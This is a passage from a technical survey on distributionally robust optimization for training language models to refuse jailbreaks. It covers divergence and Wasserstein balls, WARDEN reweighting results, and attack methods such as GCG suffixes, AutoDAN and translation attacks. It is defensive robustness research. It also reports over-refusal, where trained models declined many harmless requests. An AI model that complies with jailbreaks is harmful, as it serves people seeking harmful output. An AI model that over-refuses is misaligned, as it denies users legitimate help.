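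CVaR gives the full capped weight to examples in the worst fraction $\beta$ and none to the rest. If $\beta$ is 10%, model A's worst mixture is 90% translation and 10% suffixes, with a loss of 0.65. Role-play gets no weight, although it makes up nine-tenths of the data. This could be a problem in training, because role-play examples don't affect the update until their loss has risen enough to enter the worst tenth. KL gives every example some weight, because its weights are exponential and therefore always positive.

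### How far a rare family can grow

Suppose the adversary cares about a single attack family, perhaps because the model fails on it and nowhere else. The cheapest way to raise the family's share from $p$ to $q$ is to multiply all its examples by the same factor and shrink everything else evenly. Under KL, the divergence is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For a family with 1% of the data, setting the expression equal to a radius of 0.1 gives a share of about 8%. Zhang and colleagues chose this radius in 7 of their 16 configurations, but they apply it to small batches of examples instead of the whole dataset, which a later section covers. For the family to be the whole distribution, $q$ must be 1. The second term then vanishes and the first is $\log 100$, so the radius has to be about 4.6.

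The chi-squared divergence is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, so at a radius of 0.1 the adversary can raise the share to about 4%. Under total variation, the adversary can add the full radius to the share, raising it to 11%. The table also includes reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$, which swaps the two distributions.

| Divergence | $f(s)$ | Highest share of a 1% family at radius 0.1 | Radius for a share of 100% | Highest share of a family with no examples at radius 0.1 |
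|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $s\log s - s + 1$ | 8.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| Chi-squared | $(s-1)^2$ | 4.1% | 99 | 0% |
| CVaR, cap of 10 | 0 up to the cap, then infinite | 10% | none; needs a cap of 100 | 0% |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert s-1\rvert$ | 11% | 0.99 | 10% |
| Reverse KL | $-\log s + s - 1$ | 12.8% | no finite radius | 9.5% |

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, so the third column doesn't rank the divergences by caution. Scaling conventions also differ, and some writers put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, which would change its entries to 5.4% and 49.5.

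The divergences differ mainly in how much they penalize giving more weight to rare attack families. Raising a family's share from 1% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.14 under KL and 0.82 under chi-squared. If the family starts at one in a million, reaching the same 10% gives about 1.06 under KL and about 10,000 under chi-squared. A family whose share rises from $p$ to $q$ contributes $p\,f(q/p) = q\,f(s)/s$ to $D_f$, where $s = q/p$. For KL, $f(s)/s$ grows like $\log s$, so even a thousandfold increase in rarity adds only a moderate amount, while for chi-squared it grows like $s$. A developer who worries about attack families with only a handful of examples would therefore do better with KL than with chi-squared.

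### A family with no examples

As the family's share of the data shrinks to zero with the adversary's target $q$ fixed, the ratio $s$ goes to infinity. Under KL and chi-squared, $f(s)/s$ does too, so giving the family any weight makes the divergence infinite. The worst-case weight, proportional to $p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, is also zero when $p_i$ is zero, however high the loss, so a family with zero share in the data keeps zero share at every radius.

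A single example of an attack can make a large difference. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 harmful prompts, as many as Coalson and Hong used, and exactly one is a translation. With a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise that prompt's share from 0.02% to about 2.6%, an increase of almost 130 times. Without that prompt, the adversary can't give translations any weight, whatever the radius. At a radius of about 8.5, the natural logarithm of 5,000, the adversary can put all its weight on any single prompt, so increasing the radius further has no effect.

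Strictly, the limit applies even to individual prompts within a known family. A ball centred on the 5,000 listed prompts contains only distributions over those 5,000 strings, so none of them gives any weight to a new role-play prompt, however many role-play prompts are in the data. To cover new prompts from known families, the ball must be centred on the distribution that produced the data, with the allowance for sampling error described in the previous section.

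Wen and Yang's main objection to f-divergences in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) is the zero-share limit. They note that some earlier methods represented the adversary's distribution with a generative model but still constrained it with a KL ball, which has the same limit. Even if the generator can write new prompts, the constraint requires their probability to be zero.

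### Divergences that do admit new prompts

Some f-divergences let the adversary use prompts that appear nowhere in the data, so Wen and Yang state the limit too broadly when they apply it to f-divergences in general. Kuhn and colleagues use a wider definition that also covers distributions with new prompts. Under it, the divergence to such a distribution is finite whenever $f$ grows no faster than a straight line. As $s$ grows, $f(s)/s$ approaches one half for total variation and 1 for reverse KL, so both allow new prompts. This is why the last column of the table has nonzero entries.

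Unfortunately, these divergences say nothing about which new prompts are plausible. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the cost depends on how much probability the adversary takes away from the data, and not on where that probability goes. The adversary will therefore send all of it to the prompt with the highest loss among all possible prompts. Under total variation, a share equal to the radius can sit on that one prompt. Write $\ell_{\max}$ for its loss. The robust risk is then

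$$\varepsilon\,\ell_{\max} + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{not among the lowest } \varepsilon\}\big]$$

where the second term adds up the losses on the data after the adversary has removed the share $\varepsilon$ on which the model did best.

Suppose a model has an ASR of 5% on the training distribution and at least one jailbreak works on it every time. With a loss of 1 for each harmful answer and 0 otherwise, a total-variation radius of 0.2 gives a robust risk of 25%. This is almost the same as the 24% in the previous section, which assumed that every attack from outside the set succeeds. The extra point arises because this adversary removes only attacks that fail. The bound is correct, but it contains no information about the new attacks. It would be 25% whether such a model refuses every translated request or complies with all of them.

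The result is worse with the SFT loss, which has no upper limit. If some prompt pushes the refusal's probability down to $e^{-50}$, a radius of 0.1 adds 5 to the robust risk, which puts the upper bound on single-attempt ASR above 99%. Total variation gives a useful bound for unseen attacks only if the model has a low loss on every possible prompt, and showing that would make the divergence ball unnecessary.

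Reverse KL has a better statistical motivation. Its ball contains the distributions under which the observed data would not be too unlikely. If a family's true share is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. Giving a missing family that share produces a reverse KL divergence of $-\log(1-q)$, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ includes any share for which the chance of missing the family is at least $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. This is a sensible allowance for bad luck in sampling, but a jailbreak invented next year is missing because it doesn't exist yet. The adversary also still puts all of the allowed share on the worst possible prompt.

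Reverse KL becomes more useful when something else restricts where the new probability can go. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026), which predicts computing workloads, allows only distributions that a diffusion model can produce. The choice of generator therefore determines which new cases are plausible. A later section covers the equivalent for text.

### Back to reweighting in practice

To use the unrestricted total-variation or reverse KL ball, an algorithm has to know $\ell_{\max}$, the loss on the worst prompt that anyone could write. In the dual, this appears as an additional constraint:

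$$\eta + \lambda\,f_\infty \;\ge\; \ell_{\max}$$

where $f_\infty$ is the limit of $f(s)/s$. For KL and chi-squared $f_\infty$ is infinite, so the constraint disappears. For total variation and reverse KL it requires a search over all possible prompts, which is the problem that DRO was supposed to avoid.

Practical methods therefore usually exclude new prompts. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the DRO literature works with restricted balls, which contain only distributions over the observed data even when $f$ would allow more. Hu, Niu and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of the ball. Under the restriction, the total-variation adversary can move its share only to the worst prompt in the dataset. Model A's robust risk at a radius of 0.1 is then 0.345, which is easy to compute but doesn't account for new attacks.

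WARDEN's worst-case distribution also gives weight only to the training examples, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. WARDEN does train on inputs outside the dataset, but only because continuous adversarial training perturbs each prompt's embeddings before the reweighting starts. The divergence ball then determines how much each perturbed prompt counts.

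## Does reweighting change what the model refuses?

DRO with a divergence ball gives some training examples more weight than others, but two theoretical results give conditions under which it still selects or produces the same model as ERM. Fine-tuning a language model departs from those conditions in several ways, and the experiments with WARDEN give some idea of how much this matters.

### Why worst-case ASR ranks models like plain ASR

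ASR is the average of a 0-1 loss, which is 1 when an attack works and 0 when it fails. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that for this loss, DRO over an f-divergence ball and ERM rank any two models in the same order, as long as the robust risk is below 1.

The proof uses the fact that every jailbreak that works has the same loss, 1. Favouring one over another therefore uses up divergence without raising the average loss, so the adversary does best by multiplying the probabilities of all working jailbreaks by one factor and those of all other prompts by another. Under KL, this is the earlier calculation for a single growing family, where the family is all prompts that work. The robust risk depends on the model only through its plain ASR, and it rises with the plain ASR until the risk reaches 1.

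Suppose model C complies with 4% of the attacks in each family, and model D refuses everything except optimized suffixes, which always work:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on role-play (90% of the data) | 4% | 0% |
| ASR on translation (9%) | 4% | 0% |
| ASR on optimized suffixes (1%) | 4% | 100% |
| Plain ASR | 4% | 1% |
| Worst ASR in a KL ball of radius 0.1 | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Worst ASR if suffixes can grow to 10% of attacks | 4% | 10% |

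Model D scores better than model C under both ERM and KL-DRO, although it fails on an entire attack family. The ranking reverses under the hand-made set from the opening section, shown in the last row. In that set, the adversary has to raise or lower the weight of all suffix prompts together, including those that the model refuses. In the KL ball, it can raise the weight of only the 4% of role-play prompts that work on model C.

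This limits the value of the 0-1 certificate described earlier. The worst-case ASR over a KL ball is only the plain ASR on another scale, so it adds no information about which of two models is more robust. Models that choose their tokens at random are an exception. Each prompt then has a success probability between 0 and 1, the adversary can distinguish a prompt that works 90% of the time from one that works 10% of the time, and the rankings by worst-case ASR and plain ASR can differ.

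### The training loss becomes steeper

People don't train models on the 0-1 loss because it has no useful gradient. With a smooth loss, DRO can select a different model from ERM, as it did with models A and B. Hu and colleagues therefore also studied losses used in training. They proved that, for models that output a single number and for any solution DRO training converges to, ERM with a steeper loss could converge to it too. A steeper loss puts more weight on examples where the model is already doing badly.

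For KL, the steeper loss is easy to find, and the calculation also works for a language model. The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so the gradient of the robust risk points in the same direction as the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]$$

with $\lambda$ held at its current value. If $\ell$ is the SFT loss, $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ equals $\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)^{-1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a prompt whose refusal has a probability of 90% contributes 1.1 to the average, and one whose refusal has a probability of 1% contributes 100.

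Both losses are lowest when the model is certain to refuse. The steeper loss only changes how the model should compromise when it can't fit every example. Hu and colleagues proved that if the model could represent any function and the training distribution were fully known, DRO would have a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution.

A steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM on eight classification datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. DRO had a higher error rate on all eight, though on one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. By the ranking theorem, its worst-case error rate was higher too. DRO had the lowest worst case when they measured it by the training loss, but not when they counted errors.

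To fix this, they restricted the adversary to known groups, so that all examples in a group shared one weight. On a dataset of letters, this reduced the worst-case error over shifts between classes from 36.6% for ERM to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) tested the role of outliers directly. Zhai trained a small network to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset with about 5,000 training examples, using ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, even on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. After he removed the 1,000 examples that ERM found hardest, both became stable and more accurate than ERM. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again.

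Such cleaning would be awkward in refusal training because the examples with the highest loss include the most effective jailbreaks as well as mislabelled examples. A filter based only on loss would remove both.

### Training until the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, raise a different objection, about the solution that training reaches. They consider any method that weights each example at every step and lowers the weighted average loss. The weights may change during training, so the class includes ERM and most forms of DRO.

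Their argument starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. It predicts $\langle\theta, x_i\rangle$, the sum of the products of parameters and inputs, for a target $y_i$. With squared loss and step size $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\big(\langle\theta_t, x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The weight $q_i$ changes only how far the parameters move along $x_i$, so the total movement from the starting point is a linear combination of the $n$ input vectors however the weights change. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all $n$ targets. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters.

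A linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, can be trained on two examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and targets 1 and 3. The third parameter stays at zero because both inputs are zero there, so the only parameters that can fit both targets are (1, 2, 0). Putting 99% of the weight on the second example makes the model fit that example sooner, but training still ends at (1, 2, 0).

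The training error reaches zero if the step size is small enough and the example weights converge to positive values. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The result extends to very wide neural networks. Each parameter moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters, so the same argument applies approximately. After long training, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power of −1/4. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting point helps only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the model from fitting its training data. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the two networks' outputs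 differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a term that approaches zero as the width grows.

CAPO trains refusals with a squared loss, $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is the DPO margin between the refusal and the harmful answer, with the perturbation applied to the trained model's prompt. SFT and DPO instead use logarithmic losses, which approach zero without ever reaching it, so the parameters of a linear classifier trained with such a loss keep growing forever.

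For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues proved that the weights still don't affect the final direction of the parameters. All the methods approach the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The reason lies in the tail of the loss. For an example that the model classifies correctly by a large margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and

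$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log q)}$$

Multiplying an example's weight by 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering its margin by 4.6. That change matters a lot when margins are around 5 but very little when they are around 500. This equivalence doesn't hold for a loss with a slower, polynomial tail, and the weights can then change the final classifier.

The proof for classification doesn't extend to neural networks trained without a penalty, because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the parameters grow. Zhai and colleagues show that, with a small penalty, a very wide network assigns the same class as a max-margin model wherever the max-margin model is sufficiently confident.

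### Why fine-tuning might be different

Fine-tuning usually stops long before the limit that these theorems describe. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, followed a small image network as it learned four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it learned all four at similar rates and had made balanced progress by step 70.

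They explain the difference with a simplified model in which a distinction takes longer to learn when fewer examples bear on it. When common classes are ten times as large as rare ones, ordinary training takes about three times as long to separate the rare classes from one another. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their size removes that delay. Training to completion produces the same model either way, so reweighting helps only if training stops early.

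This is good evidence that weights can matter in a short run, although it comes from image data. CAPO runs for 360 steps and CAT for 780, with 64 examples per step. Whether that counts as early depends on how well the model has fitted the harmful prompts by then. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps DRO on some easy tasks, but cite studies of real applications in which DRO did not significantly outperform ERM even with early stopping.

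Regularization is a weaker reply. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. But LoRA typically still trains millions of parameters on a few thousand examples, so the model may be able to fit them all. The loss on harmless conversations in CAT, or CAPO's comparison with the original model, could prevent a perfect fit. By the theorem for wide networks, preventing a perfect fit makes a difference only if the training loss stays well above zero.

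The subspace argument assumes that the inputs $x_i$ stay fixed, and continuous adversarial training also breaks this assumption. CAT and CAPO compute a new perturbation for each prompt as the model changes, so the updates can keep adding directions to the subspace. The example weights also affect later perturbations, because they change the model being attacked. According to Zhai's thesis, altering the training set can make reweighting reach a different solution from ERM, but no experiment discussed here isolates this effect in a language model.

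There is better evidence that adversarial training rarely reaches zero loss, at least for images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks large enough to fit all their ordinary training images could hardly reach zero error on adversarial versions within 100 passes through the data. Adding many more parameters lowered the error only slightly, and slightly larger perturbations raised it considerably. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) explains that this is because the network has to keep its decision boundary away from a whole neighbourhood of each image, which takes much more capacity than classifying the image itself. When capacity runs out, the model cannot fit every example, and the weights influence which ones it fits.

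Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much weight a rare class needs when capacity is limited. They retrain only the last layer of a network, which has fewer parameters than there are examples. If the rare class has a share $m$ of the data, the usual remedy multiplies its weight by $r = (1-m)/m$. With $a$ parameters per example, and under simplifying assumptions about the data and the loss, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

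$$r + (r-1)\,\frac{a}{2m-a}$$

For a class with 20% of the data and one parameter for every five examples, this gives a weight of 7, compared with 4 under the usual remedy. The formula works only if $a$ is below $2m$. Above that, no finite weight equalizes the error rates.

An attack family with 1% of the data would therefore need more than 50 examples per trainable parameter. A small classifier on top of a frozen language model could meet that requirement, but LoRA trains far more parameters than there are examples. Stromberg and colleagues give solid evidence for the capacity argument, but in a setting very different from refusal training. For language models, capacity matters mainly because worst-case perturbations are hard to fit.

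### WARDEN's results

Zhang and colleagues tested whether KL weights make a difference. They added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT and kept each method's perturbations, optimizer, data and number of steps the same. In CAT and MixAT, the worst case excludes the loss on harmless conversations, so the adversary reweights only the harmful prompts.

The experiments used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The attacks were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN (which evolves whole jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm) and GCG (which uses the model's gradients to find a suffix). They also measured over-refusal with 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

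WARDEN has two main versions. One solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step by bisection, and the other learns $\lambda$ by gradient descent along with the model. The ASR figures are averages over the four attack types:

| Base method | Model | ASR, base | ASR, $\lambda$ learned | ASR, $\lambda$ solved | Harmless requests answered (base / learned / solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Mistral-7B | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5 / 95 / 95% |
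| CAPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5 / 55 / 47.5% |
| CAPO | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85 / 97.5 / 97.5% |
| CAT | Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100 / 95 / 95% |
| CAT | Zephyr-7B | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90 / 100 / 97.5% |
| CAT | Llama-2-7B | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5 / 97.5 / 97.5% |
| CAT | Llama-3-8B | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100 / 65 / 100% |
| MixAT | Zephyr-7B | 1.3% | 0% | – | 97.5 / 100 / – |
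| MixAT | Llama-3-8B | 3.1% | 1.3% | – | 90 / 100 / – |

The largest improvement was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where ASR fell by more than half, all four attack types succeeded less often, and the model answered only one fewer harmless request. This is the clearest sign that reweighting can change which harmful requests a model refuses within an ordinary training run.

However, CAPO had barely taught Mistral-7B to refuse. After training, the model still complied with 27 of the 40 direct requests, which use no jailbreak. Adding WARDEN reduced this to 13. With plain CAT, which does no reweighting, the model complied with only one, and its average ASR of 10.0% was half that of CAPO with WARDEN. The gap was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where plain CAT reached 7.5% and CAPO with WARDEN 12.1%. On both models, switching from CAPO to CAT therefore helped more than adding WARDEN's reweighting to CAPO.

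The result on Mistral-7B also fits the explanation that Zhao and Thrampoulidis give for early training. Reweighting may only have helped the model learn the hard prompts sooner, in which case plain CAPO might catch up if it ran for longer. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so their comparison can't distinguish faster learning from a lasting difference. Faster learning would still help a developer with a fixed budget.

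### Over-refusal under WARDEN

On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN nearly halved CAPO's ASR, but the number of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 39 to 19 out of 40. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. In discussing their results, Zhang and colleagues describe a smaller drop as the main exception. It occurred on Llama-3-8B, where CAT with a learned $\lambda$ reached an ASR of 0% but the model answered only 26 of the 40 harmless requests.

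CAPO doesn't train on harmless data, so nothing in it directly rewards the model for answering. This might explain the drop on Zephyr-7B, but Mistral-7B kept answering under the same method, and Llama-2-7B answered more harmless requests with WARDEN than without it. On Llama-3-8B, over-refusal appeared even though CAT does train on harmless conversations. That configuration used a radius of 0.55, but its counterpart with a solved $\lambda$ had a similar radius of 0.5 and answered all 40 requests, so the radius alone doesn't predict over-refusal.

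Average utility scores understate the problem. Zhang and colleagues' average combines the score on harmless requests with scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. For Zephyr-7B, this average fell from 79.8% to 64.9% under CAPO with WARDEN, much less than the share of harmless requests the model answered. Researchers usually run multiple-choice tests without the chat format in which a model learns to refuse, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, so a model can score well on them and still refuse a harmless request, such as one for a story.

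### How the radius and λ affect the result

Zhang and colleagues varied the radius for CAPO on Mistral-7B, solving for $\lambda$ at every step. ASR was lowest near a radius of 0.1 and rose at larger radii, while the utility scores changed little. They suggest that a larger radius lets a few very hard examples dominate training, and the arithmetic supports this. If the adversary reweights a batch of 64 examples, it can raise a single example's share of the update from 1.6% to about 10% at a radius of 0.1, and to about 25% at a radius of 0.5.

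In exact DRO, a larger radius always gives a bound that covers more distributions. But the bound applies to the training loss on the perturbed prompts, and the success rate of real attacks can still rise as the radius grows. A developer who chose the largest radius to be cautious would have got a less robust model here.

How the method sets $\lambda$ made an even larger difference. In the same setting, average ASR was 20.6% when the method solved for $\lambda$ at each step, 36.9% when it learned $\lambda$ from a starting value of 5, and 53.6% when it kept $\lambda$ fixed at 5. Plain CAPO had 44.1%, so reweighting with a fixed $\lambda$ of 5 was worse than no reweighting.

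That is surprising, since a large $\lambda$ should bring the weights close to equal and the result close to plain CAPO, but how large $\lambda$ must be depends on the size of the losses. With CAPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, the target for $h$ is 5, so a pair on which the model hasn't yet improved has a loss of about 25. At $\lambda = 5$, its weight is almost 150 times that of a pair with a loss of zero. Later, as the losses shrink, the same $\lambda$ gives nearly equal weights. A fixed $\lambda$ might therefore make the weights too uneven at the start of training and too even at the end. Solving for $\lambda$ avoids this by keeping the weights at the same radius whatever the size of the losses. In the experiment, the solved value fell quickly during training, as one would expect if the losses were shrinking.

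All these comparisons use one model and one base method. For the main results, Zhang and colleagues used validation data to choose a radius from 0.05 to 0.8 for each configuration. They left the settings of the base methods unchanged, so WARDEN had the benefit of extra tuning.

### How precise the figures are

An observed ASR of zero on only 40 behaviours is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. An attack with a true success rate of 7.2% would still fail on all 40 about one time in twenty, because $0.928^{40} \approx 0.05$. Averaging over four attack types reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each type were tested on different behaviours, since all four use the same 40.

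The fall from 27 to 13 successful direct requests on Mistral-7B is too large to attribute to the choice of behaviours. That choice could explain the small improvements, such as the one on Zephyr-7B, where MixAT let through one of 40 direct requests and WARDEN let through none.

Results also vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues tested two copies of Llama-3-8B defended with plain CAT, one released by its developers and one that Zhang's team trained. GCG succeeded on 1 of the 40 behaviours for the released copy and on 9 for the retrained one, which also answered more harmless requests. Average ASR was 1.3% and 6.3%, respectively. Neither copy used reweighting, yet the five-point difference is larger than every improvement that WARDEN made to CAT, except in the Llama-3 variant that over-refused. For MixAT, released models were compared with newly trained WARDEN models, so the comparison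 also mixes the effect of reweighting with that of retraining.

The tests include attacks that were absent from training. CAT and CAPO train on perturbed embeddings of plain requests, not on human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN prompts or GCG suffixes. WARDEN's gains against these attacks on Mistral-7B are evidence that the benefit of giving hard perturbations more weight can carry over to new text. But the KL ball's guarantee does not cover that transfer, and Zhang and colleagues list the coverage of the training data and the base attack among WARDEN's limitations.

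## Wasserstein balls: moving prompts to nearby prompts

A KL ball around a list of prompts excludes every prompt that isn't on the list, while a total-variation ball lets the adversary use any text. A Wasserstein ball allows new prompts, but the distance between each new prompt and the training prompt it replaces counts toward a fixed limit. Whether the ball covers unseen jailbreaks depends on how its designer measures that distance.

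### How new prompts enter the ball

Turning one distribution into another means moving probability from old prompts to new ones. A transport plan lists how much goes from each old prompt $z_0$ to each new prompt $z$. The ground cost $c(z,z_0)$ is the price of moving one unit of probability along that route, and the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(Q,P)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z_0)]$$

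Here $\Pi(Q,P)$ contains every plan that starts from $P$ and ends at $Q$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every $Q$ whose distance from $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a dataset has no translations, and each request is a distance of 4 from its translation. Moving 1% of the probability to translations gives a distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.04 of the data, so any Wasserstein ball with at least that radius contains it, even though its KL divergence from the data is infinite. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that when data is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample contains the true distribution with probability zero, while a Wasserstein ball can contain it.

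A single extra example also matters much less than under KL. One translation among 5,000 prompts let the KL adversary raise the share of translations to 2.6% at a radius of 0.1. The same translation hardly changes a Wasserstein ball, because the adversary still has to move nearly all the probability from the other 4,999 prompts.

Sinha and colleagues give any change of label an infinite transport cost, so that the adversary can't raise the loss just by swapping the correct answer for a wrong one. In refusal training, this keeps the refusal attached to a harmful prompt, and the model learns to refuse whatever text the adversary turns the prompt into. Changes to part of the input can also have infinite cost. Sinha and colleagues suggest this for attacks on a small region of an image, and the equivalent for prompts would let the adversary write only a suffix.

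### The dual and a simple bound

As with KL, a price $\lambda$ on the adversary's budget turns the search over distributions into something simpler. The bound of Sinha and colleagues in the section on guarantees, which used $\gamma$ for the price, holds at every price. The best price makes it exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_0)\}\Big]\Big\}$$

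The adversary replaces each prompt with the one that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the ground cost. To find it, the adversary has to search through possible prompts, whereas under KL it needed only the losses on the training data.

Suppose every training prompt has a loss of 0.1 and two possible replacements: a paraphrase at distance 1 with a loss of 0.5, and a translation at distance 4 with a loss of 2.0. The paraphrase raises the loss by 0.4 per unit of distance and the translation by 0.475, so the adversary uses only translations. With a radius of 0.5 it can translate 12.5% of the prompts, which raises the average loss to 0.1 + 0.125 × 1.9 = 0.3375. The dual gives the same answer. At $\lambda = 0.475$, the penalty on distance leaves the adversary no replacement better than the original prompt, so the expectation is 0.1 and the dual's value is 0.475 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3375.

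This reasoning also gives a bound that needs no search. Suppose the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance, which makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant of the loss. At $\lambda = L$, no move is worth its price, and therefore

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \varepsilon L$$

Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. For a language model it could be very loose, because the single most damaging change to any prompt determines $L$. If changing one word somewhere raises the loss by 5, then $L$ is at least 5, and a radius of 0.5 adds at least 2.5 to the bound. With an average loss of 0.1, the resulting limit on single-attempt ASR is about 93%, even if only a handful of prompts have such a word. (For small radii, the average size of the gradient can stand in for $L$, an approximation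 that a later section covers.)

### The smoothness that certificates need

The certificates of Sinha and colleagues avoid a single worst-case $L$ by solving the search separately for each example. This search is reliable only when the penalized loss has a single peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, and the ground cost is half the squared distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $S$, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of $\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ larger than $S$ guarantees a single peak.

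The condition also limits how far an input can move. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so the distance moved is the size of the loss gradient divided by $\lambda$. With a loss gradient of size 2 and $S = 40$, the adversary moves the input by less than 0.05. The certificate is valid at any radius but tightest at the radius corresponding to these short moves.

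Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLUs with smooth components called ELUs, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. Many language models already use smooth components, but it is harder to find a value of $S$ that holds through dozens of layers and is still small enough to allow useful moves. Strings also have no gradients, so the method has to work on embeddings, and the certificate then covers nearby embeddings instead of nearby wordings.

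### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein ball

The distance defined above limits the average move. The infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ limits the longest one: it is the smallest distance $r$ for which some plan moves no probability further than $r$. In a $W_\infty$ ball, every example may move up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The adversary can therefore treat each example separately:

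$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\max_{z:\,d(z,z_0)\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta;z)\Big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. The right-hand side is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this equivalence and credits it to earlier work by Staib and Jegelka, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a version in which labels can't change.

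Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, reach the same result through the dual. They set the ground cost equal to the ordinary distance up to $\varepsilon$ and to infinity beyond it. Every transport plan with finite cost therefore has an average cost of at most $\varepsilon$, so the limit on average cost never constrains the adversary. The optimal dual multiplier is zero, which leaves only the search within $\varepsilon$ of each example.

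Continuous adversarial training (CAT) is therefore a form of DRO. Its examples are sequences of embeddings, and the distance between two sequences of the same length is the largest distance between their vectors at any token position. The match isn't exact, because CAT searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable, while its training loss also includes the probability of the refusal.

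An adversary whose budget limits only the average perturbation can change some examples less and others more, which CAT's adversary can't do. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers against such an adversary in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Its attack doesn't alter images that the network already misclassifies and uses the budget on the rest. A jailbreaker likewise has no reason to alter a request that already works.

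Bui and colleagues tested a softer limit, with a ground cost that rises steeply beyond $\varepsilon$ instead of becoming infinite. They raised $\lambda$ whenever the average cost exceeded the budget and lowered it otherwise. On handwritten digits, ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 gave 94.0% accuracy against attacks of size 0.3 and 21.1% at 0.35. The soft version gave 94.3% and 90.1%. Part of the gain at 0.35 may come from training on perturbations larger than 0.3, which the soft limit allows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gain at the attack size used in training was modest, from 46.0% to 48.9%.

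### What counts as a nearby prompt

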